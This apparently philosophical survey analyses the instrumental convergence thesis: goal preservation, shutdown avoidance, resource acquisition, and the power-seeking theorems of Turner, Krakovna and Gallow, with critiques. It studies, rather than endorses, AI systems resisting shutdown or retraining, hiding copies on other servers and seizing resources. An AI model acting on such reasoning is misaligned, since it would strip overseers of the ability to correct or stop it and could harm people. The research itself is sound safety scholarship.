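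In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales examines the whole argument, which is that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks that seeing how it fails helps with the question of how to model advanced AI. The example of the three data centres shows one difficulty. The system loses its $3 only if somebody offers the right swaps in the right order and it doesn't notice where they lead. A capable system might notice and refuse the last swap without reorganising its preferences. Bostrom thinks an agent can even benefit from some incoherence in its beliefs, for instance by saving mental effort.

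*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second step. It objects that writers on instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal. Living things have many conflicting values, so they make trade-offs, compromises and partly random choices. When one value favours an extreme course, the others usually moderate it. The paper regards this inconsistency as a source of robustness. Having many values and compromising between them is not in itself incoherent, since one utility function can include many values. But if real inconsistency has survived long natural selection and may even be useful, we can't assume that optimisation always removes it.

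The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that coherence is too easy to achieve. A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser if its utility function gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. It is perfectly coherent and has no use for money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directedness, meaning consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. That is plausible for a system that already pursues outcomes but keeps undoing its own work, because it would get more of what it pursues if it stopped. This reason to change doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no inconsistency to correct.

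Bostrom's claim about instrumental reasons requires only rough means-end rationality, not full coherence. Suppose the system with circular preferences would rather have any of the three data centres than none, and can have one only while it is switched on. It then has a reason to stay on, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

Reasoning about means is not enough for the calculations in earlier sections. Whether a system should risk a 10% chance of a cure to gain a 90% chance depends on how it weighs probabilities, and expected utility is only one way of weighing them. Suppose a system accepts any plan that gives it at least an even chance of a cure. It reasons about means, but if it already has a 60% chance, it won't seek a second data centre. Tarsney's theorems about random agents assume expected-utility maximisation, so they do not cover this system.

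### Preferences about one's own acts

An agent that dislikes takeovers of data centres as events in the world may carry out one takeover to prevent two others. If the agent instead objects to carrying out takeovers itself, it will refuse, even though two takeovers then happen instead of one. Philosophers call this second kind of preference non-consequentialist because it concerns the agent's own acts and not only their consequences. Tarsney puts the term in scare quotes because it isn't clear that such preferences must be non-consequentialist in a strict sense, since "I carried out a takeover" could be treated as part of the outcome.

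Such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, but perhaps not Tarsney's other two grades, weak and strict convergence, as long as aversion to seeking power is no more likely than attraction to it.

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 without some computers and 0.7 with them, as in the earlier example of the cure, the digits and the paperclips. Let *x* be the value it places on the act of acquiring them, which is negative if it is averse to the act. It acquires the computers if 0.2 + *x* is greater than 0. If *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, this happens 60% of the time. It would happen 50% of the time if the computers were of no use to the agent, because attraction and aversion to the act are equally likely.

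This depends on the range being symmetric around zero. If developers trained the agent to dislike such acts, shifting the whole range down to between −1.5 and 0.5, it would acquire the computers only 35% of the time. Tarsney says a full treatment of the subject would need its own paper.

An aversion to seeking power also covers only the acts that the agent classes as power-seeking. An agent that would never seize a data centre might still accept every offer of extra computing time, and become very powerful without doing anything it is averse to.

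### Goals that reach into the future

Most convergent subgoals require an agent to give something up now for the sake of its goal later. An agent that cares only about the present moment has no reason to do this, but one that disregards only part of the future can still have a reason. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom argues that someone with so strange a preference could still reason impeccably about means. The hedonist would also have a reason to stay alive on Tuesdays, to enjoy Wednesdays.

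Impatience weakens the reason to invest but may not remove it. Suppose the pi system values a digit computed next year at a fraction *d* of a digit computed now. Building a new machine would mean computing 1 trillion fewer digits this year and 3 trillion more next year. The machine is worth building if 3*d* is greater than 1, so a system with *d* = 0.9 builds it and one with *d* = 0.2 does not. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate (a low *d*) among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology.

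However, he denies that discounting of this kind would eventually stop an agent from expanding into space. The resources that a probe gathers 100 million years from now have almost no present value, but neither do the resources used to launch it then, because the agent discounts both by nearly the same factor. Only the delay between the sacrifice and the gain matters, so in the pi example the test in every year is whether 3*d* is greater than 1.

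### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

An investment also loses value if the agent expects its goals to change before the investment pays off. Suppose the pi system is perfectly patient, but its operators will probably retrain it to make paperclips before next year. The new machine would produce digits only if the retraining did not happen. If building the machine means giving up 1 trillion digits now to gain 3 trillion later, it is worth building only if the system has more than a one in three chance of keeping its goal. The system could instead spend everything on digits now, or try to prevent the retraining.

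Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly value it yet. He suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change of goals that comes with it.

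The usual argument about an expected-utility maximiser, as with the chess robot and checkers, is that it judges any change of goal by the goal it has now. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents it, a system fixated on its utility function will never choose an action that it foresees would alter that function. "Never" is too strong, because changing goals can sometimes serve the current goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a far more intelligent being that reads a paperclip maximiser's goal from its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If refusing would mean fewer paperclips in the end, the maximiser should obey.

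In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends you have) from ends-rationality (choosing your ends for good reasons). The thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

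A critic on the discussion site LessWrong adapts one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. The critic argues that she is not irrational on either day.

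The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary for that. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They grant that it is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack the means to your goal. If Marian threw away her paint on the first evening, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and unable to produce one. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the goal has gone. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not anyone minds the failure later.

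The critic seems to be right if Marian wants a blue wall, because the wall's colour doesn't depend on what she wants on the second day. The exception would suit a different goal, such as never failing at anything she wants at the time. Another commenter puts the difference in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world on day *t*, *V*ₜ the value that the agent's goal on that day assigns to it, and *V*₀ the value that its present goal assigns to it. An agent might maximise the sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all days, or the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). Suppose a system can make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or switch goals after the first day and make 10 cakes on the second.

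| How the agent scores the future | Keeps the paperclip goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, *V*₀ | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By the goal it has each day, *V*ₜ | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An agent of the first kind has a reason to resist the switch, and one of the second kind is indifferent to it. But the commenter finds it strange that the second kind would gladly adopt any very easy goal. Another participant cites a paper in which Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter conclude that an agent will resist changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

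Southan denies that the argument depends on agents of the second kind, or on agents that ignore the future. In one example from the discussion, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a piece of cake on Tuesday. Her critics count this as a failure, but Southan doesn't, because eating the cake is no longer her goal. He suggests that she could look ahead using her current goal and still regard failing at it as irrelevant in a future where she doesn't have it. That is intelligible, but it seems to give her a conditional goal, to eat cake when someone offers it as long as she still wants to, rather than a plain goal of eating cake.

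Several commenters think the argument works only for myopic agents, which do not plan beyond the next step. Southan replies that myopia is irrelevant and that the real disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, an issue the commenter Seth Herd raised. Herd thinks a goal has the properties of a desire. It works through mechanisms that make a system choose whatever it expects to achieve the goal, and those mechanisms would stop the system from deciding to abandon it. Another commenter says that the AI systems to fear are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have such self-protecting preferences, but replies that the paper has "a narrow target", the claim that instrumental rationality alone leads an agent to preserve its goals. An argument from what AI systems will probably care about needs further assumptions,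 so it covers fewer possible agents than Omohundro and Bostrom might like.

Agents that judge the whole future by their present goals therefore have reason to preserve those goals, apart from exceptions such as threats and bargains. Having a goal and being good at choosing means to it is not enough to give an agent that reason. This argument does less to weaken the case for the other subgoals, because even an agent that could rationally drop its goal tomorrow has a reason to stay switched on today if that would help with the goal it has now.

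| Condition | Role in the thesis | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Goals about the world | Give survival and resources something to be useful for | Whether language models have goals, alone or as part of larger systems |
| Means-end reasoning | Leads from the goal to subgoals, and away from them when they stop helping | Whether a system that plans well in one domain will also plan about its own situation |
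| Capability and awareness | Let the agent recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them | How long limited capabilities will keep the risk low |
| Coherence | Needed for exact predictions about risks and trade-offs, but not for every instrumental reason | Whether avoiding exploitation requires expected-utility maximisation |
| No strong aversion to the acts required | Keeps the agent's scruples from outweighing the usefulness of the subgoal | Whether aversion is as likely as attraction when we don't know the agent's preferences |
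| Goals that reach into the future | Make present sacrifices worthwhile | How impatient an agent must be before it stops investing |
| Goals that persist | Let the agent expect later resources to serve its present goal | Whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals |

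## In what environments do different goals call for the same means?

An agent that plans well, cares about the distant future and keeps its goals may still have no reason to acquire anything if its surroundings offer nothing worth the effort. Two mathematical models describe surroundings in which convergence occurs. In one, an agent takes resources from any place where doing so yields at least as much as it uses up, unless the agent cares enough about that place. In the other, staying on is better for most goals because an agent that is switched off can reach fewer long-run outcomes.

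### Cheap expansion, rivals and weak technology

Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition depends largely on space probes that can copy themselves, so that one launch is enough to reach any number of star systems. Suppose that launching a probe uses metal the paperclip system could have turned into 1 million paperclips, and that 1,000 star systems are within range. If the probe can copy itself, the launch results in a net gain as long as the star systems yield more than 1,000 paperclips each on average. If it can't, each star system needs its own probe and has to yield more than 1 million paperclips to justify the launch. Self-copying probes can therefore make expansion worthwhile even for an agent that has little use for the extra resources.

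Rivals also make expansion less worthwhile. If they have already claimed 990 of the 1,000 star systems, the remaining ten have to yield more than 100,000 paperclips each to justify even a self-copying probe. Taking star systems from their owners would mean risking a war. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its best course would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. If it expected the simulation to end as soon as it turned aggressive, for instance, it would have a reason to behave well.

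Bostrom therefore makes his strongest claim about an agent with no serious rivals. Even that agent would eventually have to stop acquiring resources, because the expansion of the universe carries remote regions out of reach. An AI system that runs on rented computers, in a world of armed states and competing companies, is in a very different position, because its easiest way to get more computing power may be to do good work for whoever pays for the computers.

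### When does an agent leave a region alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what it would take for a powerful agent to leave part of the universe untouched. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At each step the agent takes one action in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include matter and energy, but also technology, since having a technology makes further actions possible. After a finite number of steps the agent halts. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the *n* regions:

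*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest *U*. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term in *U* is the same whatever happens there. It may still act in such a region, but only to get resources to use elsewhere.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that produces new resources and returns everything it borrows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which generate enough energy to replace what went into making them. (Their formal definition requires borrowed resources to be returned at every step, so solar panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to replace all that energy.) Suppose an indifferent agent could carry out a cheap lunch in a region using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Adding the cheap lunch would not make the plan worse, so at least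 one of the agent's best plans extracts resources from the region. The agent might still not do so, because an equally good plan might leave the region alone.

A second theorem closes that gap. If the extracted resources make possible a plan for the other regions that beats anything the agent could do without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region, but less than it cares about what the resources would add elsewhere. Suppose the paperclip system can get a utility of 100 in the rest of the universe without resources from the region where people live, and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the human region is worth at most 20 to the system, every best plan takes resources from it. If the difference is worth 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and the system may leave the region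 alone.

Any action that produces a new resource counts as "taking something", however mild, so the theorems apply equally to putting up one solar panel in a desert and stripping the biosphere. The more alarming picture comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions that can each hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with some regions counting more than others.

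Suppose the agent cares about a region containing four 0s and is indifferent to another region containing 1, 0, 1, 1. If it used only the region it cares about, it would have to burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it instead burns all four bits in the other region, it can turn all four 0s into 1s, which gives it twice as much utility. In general, if the other regions start with enough 0s, every best plan burns all the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about, or all but one.

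The agent usually also interferes with regions it does care about. It burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s until at most one is left, which is bad for any inhabitants who liked the 0s. But the agent has no reason to touch a region that contains only 1s from the start and that it values more than any other. This is an exception to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that the agent always interferes with the regions it cares about, whatever its values.

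Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that even if the asteroid belt has more to offer than the Earth, an agent could take both, and would pass over the Earth only if extracting its resources used up more than they were worth. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy.

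This is a good reply to the point about abundance, but it assumes that the agent has idle resources, because a cheap lunch has to run on resources that the rest of the plan doesn't use. If every machine the agent owns would produce more in the asteroid belt than on Earth, none is idle, and the Earth is safe for as long as that lasts. The model also contains no chance events, so an attempt to seize resources never fails unexpectedly. Other agents appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent can predict that response perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and add that survival and the need for more computing power are awkward to represent because their agent stands outside its world. Their theorems apply where extracting resources is reliable and profitable, but human resistance might make it unreliable and unprofitable.

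### Why most reward functions favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, contains the best-known theorem on the subject, which does not mention resources. The paper first appeared online in 2019 and at a conference in 2021. It uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that leads, possibly by chance, to another state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. With a discount rate *γ* (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away is worth *γ*ᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

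A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can shut down permanently or enter a workshop, from which it moves to one of three permanent jobs: making paperclips, calculating pi or looking for a cancer cure. Suppose it cares only about its average reward per step in the long run, so its time in the workshop doesn't matter. To represent ignorance about its goals, we draw the reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four permanent states. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best for one reward assignment in four.

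We can get the same figure without using probabilities. Take four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 5 and 1. There are 24 ways to distribute them among the four states, and in six of these the shutdown state gets the 10. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They take a reward function, list all its permutations (the ways of swapping rewards between states) and count how many make each option the better one. Most reward functions favour an option if, whichever reward function they start from, it is better under at least as many permutations as the alternative is. The count gives a probability only if all permutations are equally likely, as they are when the rewards are independent draws. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

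The definition of power in the paper averages over reward functions as well. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent that starts there could do, on average, if it acted optimally:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward from an optimal policy. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't influence where it already is. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the workshop has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

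Patience makes a difference. An agent with *γ* = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the shutdown state with the workshop itself, and shutdown is best half the time. With uniform rewards, the general formula for this example is:

probability that shutdown is best = 0.5 − 0.25*γ*

The result is 37.5% when *γ* is 0.5 and 27.5% when it is 0.9, and it approaches 25% as *γ* approaches 1. The three jobs matter less to an agent that discounts them heavily.

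Turner and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For any discount rate, most reward functions favour one option over another if the futures it opens up include a relabelled copy of all the futures the other opens up, and the agent has no other way of reaching either set. Real environments are rarely so symmetrical, and irregular chance events can easily break the symmetry. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, the condition is much easier to meet because only the states or cycles in which the agent could settle have to match. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it whenever the agent could settle in at least two other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while avoiding it leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour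 avoiding the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The argument depends on shutdown being permanent. If the operators always switch the agent back on after maintenance, with its goals unchanged, being off has no effect on its long-run average reward. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the difference in power between the states shrinks to nothing as *γ* approaches 1. So a patient agent has little reason of this kind to resist a shutdown it expects to be temporary.

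The action that leads to more power is not always the one that most reward functions favour. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few that do extremely well from a state can raise its power even if most would do better elsewhere. The paper's appendix includes an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power does not depend on optimality. It depends on whether changing a setting, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Each utility function that ranks death first can be turned into two that don't, by swapping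 death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. The same counting argument applies to agents that learn by trial and error, but not to an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

In examples from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, survival is a convergent means only for agents whose goals concern outcomes. The player has five possible first moves, and we can suppose the character will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the reward depends only on which move the agent makes, four in five ways of assigning the same rewards to the moves favour something other than climbing down, so most agents die. If the reward depends on where the game ends up, most ways of assigning the same rewards to the outcomes favour climbing down, because more outcomes can be reached by the ladder.

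The agent must also be able to find the options. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored so poorly that it never left the game's first room, so no change of reward could send it into the others. Turner and Tadepalli expect a later algorithm, Go-Explore, to be much easier to redirect. They speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect and so will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

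Developers don't pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals compatible with training, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

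Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping a compatible goal's rewards among the unseen states doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, so the resulting goals are also compatible. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can visit some other states repeatedly. If there are *n* of these recurring states and the agent is patient enough, at least *n* times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. With three recurring states, that again means at least three-quarters of the compatible goals that favour either option.

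The result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that training selected it at random from the goals compatible with training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training, without removing it. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained systems do not necessarily optimise the reward used to train them. Tarsney, whose decision-tree results came later, objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about both goals and environments. The reinforcement learning theorems, for example, require the agent's goal to be a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step.

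### Does counting reward functions predict anything?

Thorstad raises three challenges to the 2021 theorem. The first, premise shifting, is that an argument for catastrophe must show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, whereas Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument, as an answer to people who say we could switch off a system that was trying to take over.

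Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. Thorstad finds too little support for this. Gallow points out that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues' definition of power doesn't support the conjecture either, since an agent seeking power in this sense could be seeking a better position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

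A defender can reply that the theorem applies to most reward functions in the environments it describes, including those of agents that have no plan to disempower anyone. An agent that resists shutdown while pursuing some harmless project is already partly out of its operators' control. But how far it would go depends on its surroundings. It has no need to take power from anyone if a hidden copy on another server is enough to keep it running, but it may have a reason to stop its operators if they can find and delete every copy. The theorem doesn't cover this difference, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others. Thorstad is therefore right that the theorem does not establish the catastrophic claim, but it does support a more modest claim about shutdown.

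In the Dreamland challenge, Thorstad considers whether the threat would survive an easy fix, which is to replace the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states. The agent can move freely within this network, Dreamland, but can never leave it. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose that in the earlier example Dreamland has nine states, and staying on still leads to three jobs. The highest reward is then in Dreamland for nine of the 12 reward assignments, so under most reward functions the agent does best by retiring there.

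Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger has a simple technical solution. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

A defender does better to accept that the states are much the same and count only differences that goals might plausibly depend on. If no plausible goal distinguishes one round of sheep-counting from another, all nine Dreamland states must have the same reward and so count as one. Dreamland is then best for one assignment in four, just as shutdown was. This restriction is not arbitrary, because people build AI systems to do things in the world, and far more of the goals they might give those systems depend on the difference between a cure and a pile of paperclips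 than on the number of imaginary sheep.

But this correction makes the theorem less neutral, because somebody must first decide which states count as different, and that is partly a judgement about what agents are likely to want. The correction can also weaken the case against shutdown. If none of the plausible goals distinguishes making paperclips from calculating pi, the three jobs count as two, and shutdown is best for one assignment in three.

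Thorstad's last and deepest challenge, the inertness of permutations, develops his objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, and 18 of them favour a crime. But he doesn't help her just by luck, because he could not easily have ended up with most of the rearranged values. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of permutations that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

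Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgement.

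Krakovna and Kramar offer the best reply. Their permutations affect only states that the agent never encountered, so its behaviour in training cannot rule any of them out. This explains how an agent could perform perfectly in training and still have values its designers would not want, but it doesn't justify treating all the compatible goals as equally likely. Training can generalise in a regular way even when it generalises wrongly. The CoinRun agent, for example, headed for the end of the level, a simple target that had always coincided with the coin, rather than following a randomly permuted goal. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to have learned enough about morality to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity.

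In the example with three jobs, the reward assignments that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by three to one. For the agent to have a 90% chance of favouring shutdown, training would have to make each assignment that favours it 27 times as likely as each of the others. With 999 permanent alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the factor would be 8,991. If training adjusts an agent's values one outcome at a time, a larger world therefore makes the designers' task much harder. But if training gives the agent a general disposition, such as stopping when its operators ask, the number of alternatives may hardly matter, just as the number of possible crimes hardly matters to Thorstad. Counting reward functions can't settle which description is closer to the truth, because that depends on how training generalises to situations the agent has never seen.

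## When do different goals call for different means?

Gallow also asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do, but his answer supports the thesis much less than the theorems of Turner and others do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* describes his paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, as arguing that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies, but his results are more specific. He works out how often random desires favour one act over another.

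Gallow starts by setting aside two doubts. A machine might be intelligent without wanting anything, and an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things it could want. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia, his superintelligent agent with unknown desires, does have desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires unless somebody designs them carefully.

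### Desires as values of possible worlds

A possible world here is a complete way things could turn out. Gallow, in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, explains that it includes all of history and every region of space. Sia's desires are a function *D* that gives each world *W* a number, which is higher the better *W* satisfies Sia. If *P*ₐ(*W*) is how likely Sia thinks *W* is, supposing it performs act *A*, then:

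expected utility of *A* = the sum, over all worlds, of *P*ₐ(*W*) × *D*(*W*)

The amount of detail in a world affects which preferences Sia can have. Suppose Sia mainly wants digits of pi and is deciding whether to pause its calculations and take humanity's atoms for other uses. If a world includes only how many digits exist at the end, either act could lead to the same world. Gallow calls this a small-world decision. In a grand-world decision, a world also includes what Sia did, so two different acts can't lead to the same world, and Sia can have preferences about the acts themselves. For instance, it might prefer not to interrupt its work.

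In a small-world decision, where an agent cares only about what it gets and not how it gets it, some acts can never be uniquely best. Suppose Sia can guarantee a cancer cure, guarantee a record calculation of pi, guarantee a warehouse of paperclips, or take a gamble that could produce any of the three. Whatever Sia wants, at least one of the guarantees is as good as the gamble. In a grand-world version of the decision, Sia might enjoy not knowing what will happen, and so prefer the gamble. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act better than all the others (Proposition 2). He uses grand worlds for most of his results because real agents can care about how they get what they want. Much of the earlier formal work assumes small worlds.

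That some desires favour an act doesn't tell us how likely Sia is to choose it. For that, Gallow needs a probability distribution over desires, and he says that Sia's desires are "sampled randomly" if the distribution meets these conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy Sia to the same degree, *μ*.
- Each world is as likely to exceed *μ* by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
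- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values any other.

A technical condition also rules out exact ties. Gallow then counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia has more than a 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* available acts.

### One-off choices

When Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different prospects, random desires favour each act half the time (Proposition 3). Take the earlier case in which a second data centre would raise the chance of a cancer cure from 60% to 90%, and assume that an attempt to seize it would certainly succeed. The expected utility of seizing it minus that of leaving it alone is:

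0.9 × *D*(cure, seized) + 0.1 × *D*(no cure, seized) − 0.6 × *D*(cure, not seized) − 0.4 × *D*(no cure, not seized)

The weights add up to zero, so *μ* cancels out. Each remaining term is as likely to be positive as negative, and so is the total. The data centre makes a cure more likely, but a Sia with random desires is as likely to dislike a cure as to want one.

With three or more acts, the chances can be unequal, because an act has to beat all its rivals at once. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5). That is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four and about 0.2% with ten. An act comes close to this minimum if its expected utility is always about average. Sia then chooses it only when every other act is worse than average, which is as likely as getting tails on all of *n* − 1 coin tosses.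 The maximum probability for any one-off act is 1/2, because an act beats any single rival only half the time and can't beat all of them more often than that.

Where an act falls between these limits depends on how much it leaves to chance. Suppose the values of the worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The spread of the possible expected utilities of an act *A* is then proportional to √(Σ *P*ₐ(*W*)²), the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for an act with one certain outcome, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for an act with four. An act with many possible outcomes usually has a middling expected utility, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. An act with a certain outcome is more often very good or very bad, and Sia is likely to choose it when it is very good. Gallow proves that the less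 an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it (Proposition 4).

The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three available acts 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Acts with one, two and four equally likely outcomes would give these figures, yet Sia would still be equally likely to prefer either act in any pair. Even if the other two acts had 100 equally likely outcomes each, Sia would choose the act with one certain outcome only about 48% of the time. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is unlikely to say either.

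This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. Sia can't know what it will choose once it is smarter, so enhancing its cognition may leave more to chance than leaving it unchanged. Gallow adds that the survival of a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable than its death would.

### Choices that lead to other choices

Convergent subgoals are supposed to help an agent later, so they matter most when one choice leads to another. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan in such cases. On the orthodox view, Sia should be a "sophisticated" chooser, which predicts what it will prefer to do at the last stage, treats that as fixed, and works backwards from there. A "resolute" chooser instead picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step is no longer best.

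Gallow shows the difference with a puzzle in which Sia wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if and only if Sia is going to hand one back. If Sia knows what the predictor did, handing one back only loses a paperclip, so it won't, and it ends up with none. But Sia can give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Gallow assumes that Sia does whatever it would be most pleased to learn it had done, so an ignorant Sia hands one back, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up the 90 to stay ignorant and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands one back as planned and ends up with 99. A Sia that could bind itself in advance would act like a resolute one.

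**More choices later.** In a simpler case, Take or Wait, Sia can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose there are ten prizes, Sia knows what they are, and their values are independent draws from the same distribution. A sophisticated Sia reasons backward from the last day. On day 9, it would wait only if it preferred the tenth prize to the ninth, so reaching day 9 is worth as much as the better of the two. Reaching day 8 is worth as much as the best of the last three, and so on. On day 1, Sia therefore compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Each prize is equally likely to be the best of the ten, so the probability that Sia waits is 9/10.

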